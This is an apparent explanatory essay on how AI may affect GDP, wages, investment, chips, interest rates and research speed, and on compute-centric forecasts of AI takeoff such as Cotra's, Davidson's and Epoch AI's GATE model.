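| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
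| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **TFP, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Average wage, compared with no AI** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
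| **Cognitive wage, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Net return to capital (6.5% with no AI)** | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| **Labor's share of income (60% with no AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment (3.8% with no AI)** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The rows in bold are results, and the rows above them are assumptions. Two more assumptions cover how hard it is for laid-off cognitive workers to move into other occupations and how quickly employers in those occupations advertise new jobs. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. When they ran each respondent's answers through the model, the median GDP gain was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the gains ranged from 3% to 19%.

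The modest scenario closely matches Acemoglu's forecast. AI does 4% of all work in the scenario and 4.6% in his forecast, and it raises TFP by 0.7% in both, though in the scenario this happens by 2030. GDP in the scenario rises by 1.6%, more than TFP, because firms also build up 2.3% more capital. Acemoglu's 0.71% is a gain in TFP, so it isn't directly comparable with a GDP forecast.

The extreme scenario is a good test of Hulten's formula, which is meant for small changes. Labor's share is 0.6, AI does 30% of the work, and the gain on that work is 0.8 (the natural logarithm of 2.23, the factor by which productivity rises). The formula gives a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.144, and the model's exact equation gives 0.122. So even for a change this large, holding spending shares fixed overstates the gain by less than a fifth. This happens because Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks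 are poor substitutes for each other, so people spend a smaller share of their money on the tasks that AI makes cheaper.

The formula's 0.144 is also about twenty times Acemoglu's 0.0071, though both come from the same multiplication. For the larger figure, AI does six and a half times as much of the work, and the gain on each piece is about three times as large. Economists' disagreement over whether AI's effect will be tiny or huge is therefore mostly about these assumptions about AI, and only a little about Hulten's theorem.

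Prices matter more for who receives the gain. In the substantial scenario, wages rise by only 1.9%. AI needs equipment, and in the model savers supply more capital only for a better return, so the cost of renting capital rises by 4.6%. If the return to capital stayed where it was, productivity gains would go to workers and the average wage would end up about 5.5% higher.

How far the return has to rise depends on the *elasticity of capital supply*, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the cost of renting capital goes up by 1%. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 and then tried other values. In the extreme scenario, an elasticity of 1 raises GDP by 21% and leaves the average wage 9% lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%. Many long-run models assume a fixed return to capital, which already implies that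 the average worker will gain.

Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high elasticity because companies can build data centres within a year or two with money from around the world. However, their model has only one kind of capital, so it cannot include a shortage of AI chips in particular, with buyers bidding up the price.

The path of AI is set outside the model, so even the boom in the extreme scenario doesn't lead to better AI than the economists assumed at the start. Faster growth does fund more research, but by 2030 this makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The economists say this effect is probably a lower bound, because research in their model never improves AI's ability to automate work. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason their forecasts stop at 2030.

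### The case for small estimates

There are decent reasons to expect a small impact, and the best is slow adoption. Electricity took about thirty years to show up in productivity figures. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues put the share of work done with it far lower, since a firm that has adopted AI may use it for only a few tasks and only some of the time. Regulation also slows adoption, and the IMF team estimated that it could cut Europe's gains by over 30% if it halved exposure to AI in the areas it covers.

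Bottlenecks are another reason. If tasks are poor substitutes, the ones AI cannot do limit how much the whole economy gains from the ones it can. If AI did its 4% of all work in the modest scenario for free, TFP would rise by only about 5% by the exact equation. If it did the extreme scenario's 30% for free, TFP would rise by about 49%, which is large but far from unlimited. Making AI better at tasks it already does soon stops helping much, so larger gains require AI to take on more kinds of work.

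Acemoglu adds that the early experiments studied easy tasks, where workers can quickly learn what a good answer looks like. In one study, workers with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more after three. Tasks that depend heavily on context, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, may show smaller savings. Allowing for this, he lowers his ten-year estimate to below 0.53%. Korinek and colleagues also start from cautious gains of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, in line with field trials, although an analysis of conversations with Claude had suggested 1.6.

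I would not lean on all of these equally.

Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect a small economic impact from AI over the next five years, but a weaker one over the next twenty. The arguments about bottlenecks and easy tasks depend on which tasks AI does badly, and the low forecasts hold that set of tasks fixed. If AI already did 1.4% of all work in mid-2026, that share only has to roughly triple by 2034 to reach Acemoglu's 4.6%.

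### The official baseline

Many forecasters take their ordinary growth path from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares nonpartisan economic and budget projections for the US Congress. In 2023, for instance, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek started from CBO's projection that productivity would grow 1.5% a year and added AI's effects on top.

CBO's baseline now includes some effect from AI. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. That includes a boost to productivity growth of 0.1 percentage points a year from AI, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that output will be 1% higher by 2036 than it would have been without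 AI. Adding a full estimate of AI's effect to CBO's baseline therefore counts that 1% twice. The double count is small relative to a forecast gain of 32%, but large relative to Acemoglu's 0.71%.

CBO's baseline assumes a particular set of tax and spending laws but no particular path for AI. It keeps current laws in place, whether or not that is likely, so that Congress can measure new bills against the result. AI's contribution is part of a best guess, and CBO's January forecast aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO, 2026). CBO lists AI-driven growth among its main uncertainties.

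CBO's published range gives some idea of how large an AI effect that uncertainty covers. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2036. If AI raised GDP by 8.3% by 2030, as in the substantial scenario, and then added nothing more, average growth over the twelve years would be about 0.7 percentage points higher, assuming unchanged inflation. Starting from the middle of the range, growth would stay within it. The extreme scenario's 32% gain would add about 2.3 points and take growth to roughly 6%, well above the range.

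Small differences in productivity growth have large effects on the federal debt. In CBO's 2025 baseline, debt reaches 156% of GDP by 2055. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) describes an alternative CBO projection in which productivity grows half a percentage point faster per year and debt reaches 113%. But a calculation that changes only productivity leaves out what happens to workers. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which debt levels off as a share of the economy if AI brings strong productivity growth without mass unemployment. How much the budget improves depends on how many people lose their jobs and how much the government spends to help them.

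## How is AI already changing growth, prices and labor demand?

CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, but spending on AI is already having a larger effect. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, 2026, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*). One quarter is weak evidence, and growth in the second quarter was only 2.2%. But the government raised its third-quarter figure from an initial 3.4%, partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it first counted.

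AI affects the price of chips, the cost of borrowing, the demand for workers and the speed of AI research. Some of these effects bring transformative AI closer and others delay it.

### Income and investment

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, because GDP includes investment whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. This boost lasts only while construction continues. If the AI then makes workers more productive, output rises again. Both effects give developers a larger economy to raise money from, so a forecast that leaves them out will tend to put AI's arrival too late.

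US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4%, according to the government's first estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). This investment adds much less to GDP, which counts only what a country produces itself. If a firm installs $10 million of servers in Ohio and $9 million of that goes to suppliers in Taiwan, US investment rises by $10 million, imports rise by $9 million and GDP rises by $1 million. About 90% of US high-tech equipment comes from abroad, according to the Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026, *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*).

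*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that AI spending, net of imports, added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts, the estimate would have been about 1.2 points. The method relies on broad categories, such as software and power facilities, that include plenty of spending unrelated to AI.

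AI's share of the economy is still fairly small but rising fast. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) puts investment in AI data centres at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter, and in all computing infrastructure at about 1.5%. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that completing the projects now in the pipeline would take an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share than the US spent on its canal, railroad or highway booms.

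AI investment is getting harder to finance. Five large technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Their investment will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time, and they increasingly depend on leases and outside lenders. The research firm TrendForce nevertheless expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to invest over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce raised its forecast for investment growth that year from 50% to 60%.

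Cotra's model capped the cost of a single training run at 1% of GDP, which she expected developers to reach only in the 2040s. The figures above cover all AI infrastructure, so they don't show that any run is near her cap. However, they show that AI's share of GDP can double within a few years while GDP grows by a few percent.

AI also supports growth through share prices, since people who feel richer spend more. In August, Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated that if household wealth stayed flat in 2026 after inflation, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A fall of around 7% in US share prices over the second half of the year would be enough to cause this. Share prices depend partly on hopes for AI, so adding AI's effect to a 2026 baseline would count some of that effect twice, as with CBO's projection.

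### Why a booming AI sector barely shows up in GDP

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine moving every US data centre and AI lab to an island, which buys electricity and labor from the mainland. They then calculate the island's GDP for 2025:

$110 billion of training compute + $164 billion of AI services − $23 billion of power and labor ≈ $251 billion

This is about equal to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and it grew by about 145% in a year, or about 2,600% after adjusting for quality. The adjustment is so large because the lowest price per token (a fragment of a word) for a model of a given ability fell by about 97% a year. Answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by less, about 94% a year.

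Ordinary GDP misses most of this growth. Prices fall nearly as fast as output rises, so spending on AI grows much more slowly than output. Businesses also buy much of the AI to make other products, and GDP leaves out such inputs to avoid counting them twice, just as it counts bread but not the flour the baker buys.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been four percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains in AI had passed into final goods. They offer this as an upper bound, and it is probably far too high. They measure quality by test scores, and a model that scores better may not be worth proportionally more to its users. They also had to assume that developers split their compute equally between training and serving customers. One reader of the newsletter Import AI objected to the whole project, arguing that GDP is a trailing indicator that confirms a transformation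 after it happens.

For forecasting, the 145% growth rate is more useful than the 2,600% one because it needs no adjustment for quality. Three more years at that rate would take the AI sector from $251 billion to $3.7 trillion, or about a tenth of US GDP. Growth may well slow before then, given how much of the investment now relies on borrowing. But a sector can more than double every year while GDP grows at an ordinary 2% or 3%, so a forecaster who waits for GDP to move will update the baseline late.

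### Chips, memory and electricity

A shortage of chips would delay AI by raising their price, which Cotra's forecast fixes in advance.

AI hardware prices are falling by one measure and rising by another. Soto and colleagues show that the cost of a leading AI chip per unit of compute is still falling. Yet Fiori and colleagues find that import prices of computers and semiconductors, which had fallen for decades, are now rising, even after allowing for better quality. Both findings can be true because Soto and colleagues compare each new chip at its release, while the import index covers what buyers currently pay for many kinds of equipment, including memory. Fast memory has become a bottleneck for large models, and two Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip. TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a server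 rack in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Some of that $1.5 trillion will therefore go to higher prices instead of more computers.

Chip rental prices would be a good measure of scarcity. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, so a steady or rising rent suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. Korinek and McKelvey assume a constant rent for each type of chip but note that compute prices are now rising. If rents rose, a developer with a fixed budget would train a smaller model than the forecast allows.

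Getting a grid connection is a harder problem than the price of electricity. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, power cost about $12 billion in 2025, compared with $219 billion of spending on compute, so compute would cost only about 5% more even if electricity doubled in price.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that use by data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50%. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, Asianet Newsable reported that month. This is up from about 485 in 2025, which implies growth of about 16% a year. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging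 and power equipment to limit growth.

Van Nieuwerburgh's pipeline of planned data centres includes 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year. This is far more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030, and the two-year difference can't explain the gap. The IEA thinks developers will not build everything they have planned. If it is right, money alone will speed AI up less than one would expect from the investment figures.

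The IEA's forecasts raise the fixed-baseline problem too. In 2025 it published several cases, with faster and slower growth of data centres. If GDP were the same in every case, the fast case would include the electricity that data centres use but not the extra electricity that a richer world would use for everything else. That second amount could be large. The world uses nearly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. If AI made world GDP 1.6% larger, the gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for the US, and electricity use rose by half that percentage, the world would need about 240 extra terawatt-hours a year, almost half of the increase the IEA projects for data centres. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* does address the link with an analysis of GDP, which includes contributions from economists at the OECD. When comparing energy cases, it is worth checking whether GDP changes along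 with AI.

### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that investors' expectations about AI should already be visible in the bond market. The *real* interest rate is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In a standard model from economics,

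r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, the real rate is 3% with 2% growth and 31% with 30% growth. Chow and colleagues conclude that if long-term real rates are low, investors do not expect transformative AI soon. They also found that real rates have tended to be higher where people expected more growth.

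How much the prospect of AI-driven growth raises interest rates depends heavily on how confident investors are. Suppose a bond pays out in thirty years, and growth is 2% for the first twenty and 30% for the last ten. If investors were certain of this, the formula would give a yearly rate of about 12%. At a 50% chance it gives 5.1%, and at a 10% chance only 3.3%, barely above the 3% without AI. The payout is worth most in the future where AI didn't make people rich, so investors who think that future is likely will still pay nearly the usual price for the bond. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but they may still see a modest chance of it.

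Another objection is that workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. A trader who bets on higher rates in twenty years may also run out of money before being proved right, so prices may reflect the views of people who have thought little about AI. Rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government debt or a war that raises oil prices.

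*Strong growth and firm inflation to prompt more hikes*, an undated Capital Economics forecast, predicts that the Federal Reserve will raise its rate by another half point to a peak of 4.25–4.50% early the following year, which implies a rate of 3.75–4.00% at the time. Consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, or 3.3% without food and energy, so the short-term real rate was between about zero and 0.7%. A real rate this low doesn't suggest an imminent boom, but the Federal Reserve sets that rate, and Chow and colleagues' argument concerns bonds that run for decades. Thirty-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded around 2.5% in 2025, which in the example above would mean that investors gave transformative AI little weight.

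Higher interest rates would delay AI by making data centres more expensive to finance, though perhaps not by much. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts thirty, the yearly cost is about 17% of the purchase price at a 3% real rate and about 20% at 6%, so the same budget buys about 15% less. If effective compute grows as fast as in Cotra's model, that would delay AI by about three months.

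Houses last much longer than chips, so higher rates affect them far more. The same three-point rise increases the yearly cost of a thirty-year building by almost half. US housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, while Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres squeezed out home building. Both could be right if borrowing for data centres helps keep rates high. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to raise the interest rate at which the economy is in balance, but inflation and energy prices are also pushing rates up.

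### Jobs and wages

Whether AI reduces the demand for workers depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose an accounting firm spends half its staff's time preparing tax returns, and AI halves the time each return takes. The firm now needs 25% fewer hours for the same work. If it passes the saving on and customers buy a third more accounting, it needs as many staff as before (0.75 × 1.33 = 1). If they buy more than that, it needs more staff. The staff would also spend a larger share of their time on tasks AI does badly, such as calming upset clients.

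This effect could raise or lower a forecast of AI progress. If wages fall in the jobs AI can do, replacing workers saves less, and AI companies earn less to invest. But if the tasks AI cannot do become scarcer and more expensive, automating them becomes more profitable.

As of July 2026, Soto and colleagues saw a construction boom and no broad loss of jobs. Productivity has grown faster in industries with high exposure to AI, but the trends in high- and low-exposure industries have been fairly steady. Only a widening gap would suggest that AI was responsible, and even then other trends in those industries could be the cause. Soto and colleagues also note that many experiments measure how fast someone completes one task, but a programmer who writes code 10% faster may still wait just as long for a colleague to approve it.

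The clearest effects are on young workers. Early evidence cited by Soto and colleagues suggests that firms using AI are hiring fewer juniors rather than laying people off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other occupations, with little change in pay. A forecaster who watched only layoffs or wages would have missed this decline. Capital Economics expects the unemployment rate to fall below 4% next year, partly because the supply of workers is weak, so the rate could stay low even if AI reduced hiring.

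### Research

In Cotra's model, faster research can matter more than faster GDP growth, and two leading developers have recently published figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to customers. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

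Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to extra compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

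The two companies' figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose two-to-four-hour tasks make up half of all research work, and agents complete 46% of them. That frees 23% of researchers' time, so the same staff can do about 30% more. But research also needs compute for experiments, and if progress depends equally on labor and compute, 30% more labor makes it only about 14% faster (the square root of 1.3 is about 1.14). That would be hard to spot in an index that covers a few models a year. OpenAI's figures probably also overstate the time saved, since people choose which tasks to give to agents and have to check the results.

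### When is a fixed baseline good enough?

A fixed baseline does no harm if the feedback it leaves out is small compared with the forecast's existing uncertainty. To check this, a forecaster can estimate how far each feedback channel would move the answer by the end of the forecast period, add up these movements with their signs, and divide the total by the forecast's standard deviation (its typical error).

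Half a standard deviation is a reasonable limit. If a forecast has a typical random error of *s* and leaves out a feedback that would move it by *b*, the total error is

√(s² + b²)

When *b* is half of *s*, the total error is only 12% larger than *s*. When *b* equals *s*, it is 41% larger.

The table applies this to the effective compute a leading developer can afford, in orders of magnitude. The inputs are rough guesses informed by the measurements above.

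| Channel | Two years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger GDP | +0.01 (one extra point of growth a year) | +0.29 (10% growth instead of 3% in the last ten years) |
| Larger share of GDP spent on AI | +0.10 (25% more) | +0.48 (three times as much) |
| Dearer chips | −0.08 (20% above trend) | −0.30 (twice the trend price) |
| Higher real interest rates | −0.02 (one point) | −0.07 (three points) |
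| Faster research | +0.14 (15% faster) | +1.5 (twice as fast in the last ten years) |
| **Total** | **+0.15** | **+1.9** |

The two-year column assumes that algorithms otherwise become three times as efficient each year, the estimate that Korinek and McKelvey use. The twenty-year column uses Cotra's slower pace of a doubling every two years.

If the two-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, the feedback is 0.37 standard deviations and a fixed baseline is good enough. This depends on the estimate that AI makes research 15% faster. If it were 30%, the total feedback would be 0.29 orders of magnitude and a fixed baseline would no longer be good enough. The other four channels almost cancel out, so over two years it is much safer to hold GDP fixed than the pace of research.

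The twenty-year example is Cotra's forecast of when developers can afford transformative AI. The medians of her anchors, with her weights, have a standard deviation of about 3.1 orders of magnitude. The feedback is 0.6 standard deviations, so the forecast fails. If GDP growth were the only feedback, the forecast would pass easily, at 0.09, and even ten years of 30% growth would raise that only to about 0.3. Research accounts for most of the total here too. If algorithmic progress is capped at a thousandfold, faster research again adds nothing by the end, so the total falls to 0.4 and the forecast passes.

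The more uncertain a forecast is, the more easily it passes, so a vague forecast can pass even when the feedback is large. Someone preparing for unusually early AI should also use a stricter limit. With a normal distribution, a shift of half a standard deviation toward earlier dates raises the chance of a result more than two standard deviations early from 2.3% to 6.7%.

The test also needs a different standard deviation when estimating a policy's effect. To estimate how long a chip tax would delay AI, a forecaster runs the model with and without the tax. Most of the uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs affects both runs in the same way, so it largely cancels out. The remaining uncertainty may be much smaller than 3.1 orders of magnitude, and a feedback that was negligible when forecasting the date could be as large as the effect of the tax.

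## How do models with feedback work, and how far do they move the forecast?

Faster research and a larger economy strengthen each other, but the twenty-year example adds up each feedback separately. To capture the interaction, a modeller has to simulate the whole loop, recalculating every quantity at each step. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy did this in 2023 with a model that extends Cotra's, and Epoch AI did so in 2025 with GATE.

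### Davidson's loop

Cotra asked when developers could afford transformative AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, an interval he calls takeoff. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so the first 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year. AI "could" do the work, whether or not firms have actually handed it over, if they would profit from doing so, could reorganise to do so within a year, and there are enough chips to run AI in place of all the people involved.

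Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of tasks. The evidence for this gap is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be needed, which would make the gap nearly 100,000-fold. An extrapolation from how intelligence varies with brain size gives a gap of only about 100-fold. He considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

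His Full Takeoff Model crosses this gap in small steps of time. Each step works like this:

1. Spending on the largest training run, the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms together give the effective compute of that run.
2. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
3. AI does those tasks in the wider economy, in chip design and in research on algorithms, so all three speed up.
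4. The larger economy spends more on the next run, and better chips and algorithms get more out of each dollar.

The next step then starts from the new figures.

Step 3 needs a rule for how much output rises when AI takes over some tasks but not others. Leaving out buildings and machines, Davidson's rule comes down to

Y = [x(A/x)^ρ + (1 − x)(L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is the number of people, A is the number of AI workers (counted as human equivalents) and x is the share of tasks that AI does. ρ is negative and measures how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others, with more negative values meaning a tighter bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

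Suppose AI does half of all tasks, and set L and the original output at 1. People move into the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much labor. If there are as many AI workers as people, the automated tasks also get twice as much labor, and output doubles. With ten AI workers per person, output is 4.6 times the original, and with a hundred it is 6.6 times. Even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise it only eightfold, because people can't do their half any faster. When AI does a share x of tasks, the ceiling is 1/(1 − x)³, which is about 2 at 20% of tasks and 64 at 75%.

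Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect. Sceptics of rapid growth often raise it, but Davidson told a reader that his model already includes it. As AI makes a task abundant, output depends less on that task and more on the scarce ones.

In the full model, some tasks can also be done only by physical capital, not by people or AI. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts the GDP limit at about fourfold. In software research, the chips needed for experiments play the role of capital.

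### Eight years, twelve years, five years

Davidson built up his estimate in stages, so it is possible to see what each addition did.

He started with a toy calculation in which developers only demonstrate AI and nobody puts it to work. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers use a rising share of the world's chips for their largest run, and by about 0.4 a year once that share stops rising. The rising share provides one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take about eight years at 0.4 a year.

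| Version | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy calculation, no AI at work | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The full model then represented human investment in more detail, including the delay between designing a better chip and producing it, and the duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. These additions lengthened takeoff to 12 years. Letting AI do some of the work in research and the economy cut it to five.

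The toy calculation leaves out both the frictions and the feedback, and it misses the five-year answer by three years. Adding only the frictions increases the error to seven years. A forecaster can therefore make a fixed-economy model's answer worse by adding only realistic effects that slow AI down. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and add only the effects that speed AI up.

The last row shows runs with varied inputs. Davidson excluded combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for AI finding research easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of runs range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. After allowing for factors the model leaves out, such as slow adoption and sudden leaps in ability, his own 80% range was 0.3 to 20 years, with the median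 still three years.

### 2043 instead of 2053

Davidson also ran his model on the same range of compute requirements as Cotra's method. The median year for AI that could do all cognitive work is 2043 in his model and 2053 with her method. Cotra's own median in 2020 was 2050, but that was for transformative AI. Full automation is a higher bar, so Davidson raised the compute requirement tenfold. In Cotra's model, that adds about three and a half years, which explains the later date.

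The largest difference between the two forecasts comes from the help AI gives before it can do everything. This help speeds up research on chips and algorithms and makes the economy larger, and Davidson estimates that it brings full automation about six years closer.

Spending accounts for about two more years. In Cotra's model, spending on the largest training run grows at only 3% a year once it reaches a few hundred billion dollars. In Davidson's, it doubles every three years or so until it reaches about 1% of *world* output, which in most simulations happens only after full automation, if at all.

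The remaining difference is in how developers use their chips. A model often does better if it can think for longer or try many answers. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time developers can train AI that matches people, they will have far more computing power for running AI than they need, so they could train a smaller model and run it for longer. Davidson estimates that this saves about five years.

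These figures add up to 13 years rather than ten because Davidson's extra frictions push the date back, and because he estimated the effects with his best-guess inputs instead of the median of many runs. Only the first of the three effects is a feedback, so a forecaster who kept Cotra's fixed economy but revised the other two inputs would close much of the gap.

Six years is also more than the two years and eight months in the earlier arithmetic, which doubled the pace of algorithmic research from 2042. In Davidson's model, AI starts helping earlier and also helps with chip design. The speedup also depends on the size of the gap. If full automation needs a fixed amount of compute, a larger gap brings it sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then arrives earlier and has longer to help. Uncertainty about the gap therefore makes the strength of the feedback uncertain too.

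The median date isn't very stable either. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's online guide, gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. When Davidson tried a median compute requirement 100,000 times lower, the date moved to about 2034. Changing that one input shifted the date by almost a decade, more than all the feedback did.

### How long an ordinary baseline lasts

The simulations also show when 3% growth stops being a reasonable assumption. The table gives the median time in which each quantity doubles.

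| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |
| Compute per dollar doubles in | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms doubles in | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |

Ten years out, world output grows by about 3.3% a year, and an ordinary baseline is accurate. Five years out, it grows by 8.6%, well above its old rate. Transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, arrives three years later, when growth reaches about 33%.

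This would be sudden by historical standards. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, world output took 539 years to double in the period ending in 1500 and 33 years in the period ending in 1913. The doubling time shrank by a factor of two to three at each step between. Davidson expects it to shrink by a factor of three or four a couple of times within years.

The table suggests that GDP plays a larger role than the earlier rough estimates did. Between ten years and two years before full automation, the larger economy adds about 0.37 doublings a year to the growth rate of effective compute, better algorithms add 0.49, and cheaper chips add 0.51. But Davidson thinks the GDP figures are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, since neither has to win over customers. If he is right, feedback from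 research is still more important to include than feedback from GDP.

Davidson's loop is also incomplete, because GDP responds to AI but the share of GDP invested in AI follows a path he set by hand. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending accelerates to a preset pace. Davidson calls these assumptions hacky. He expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years after the wake-up. Investment by the five large technology companies has doubled about every two years since 2020. That investment covers more than AI chips, but its growth suggests his path was too slow. His model also leaves out the possibility that firms running AI bid up chip prices, which he mentions but did not analyse.

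### GATE: letting the model choose the investment

GATE replaces Davidson's preset spending path with a decision about how much to spend. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules. The AI development module turns investment into effective compute. Better algorithms improve every chip already installed, while better chip designs help only new purchases. The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The macroeconomic module calculates output from digital workers, people, capital and fixed resources such as land. Some of that output is then invested in AI.

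At every moment, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides the chips between training and running AI. It aims to give a typical household the best possible consumption over all future time, counting later consumption somewhat less. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much compute each level of automation will take. Epoch AI used a planner partly to avoid guessing how AI companies will compete.

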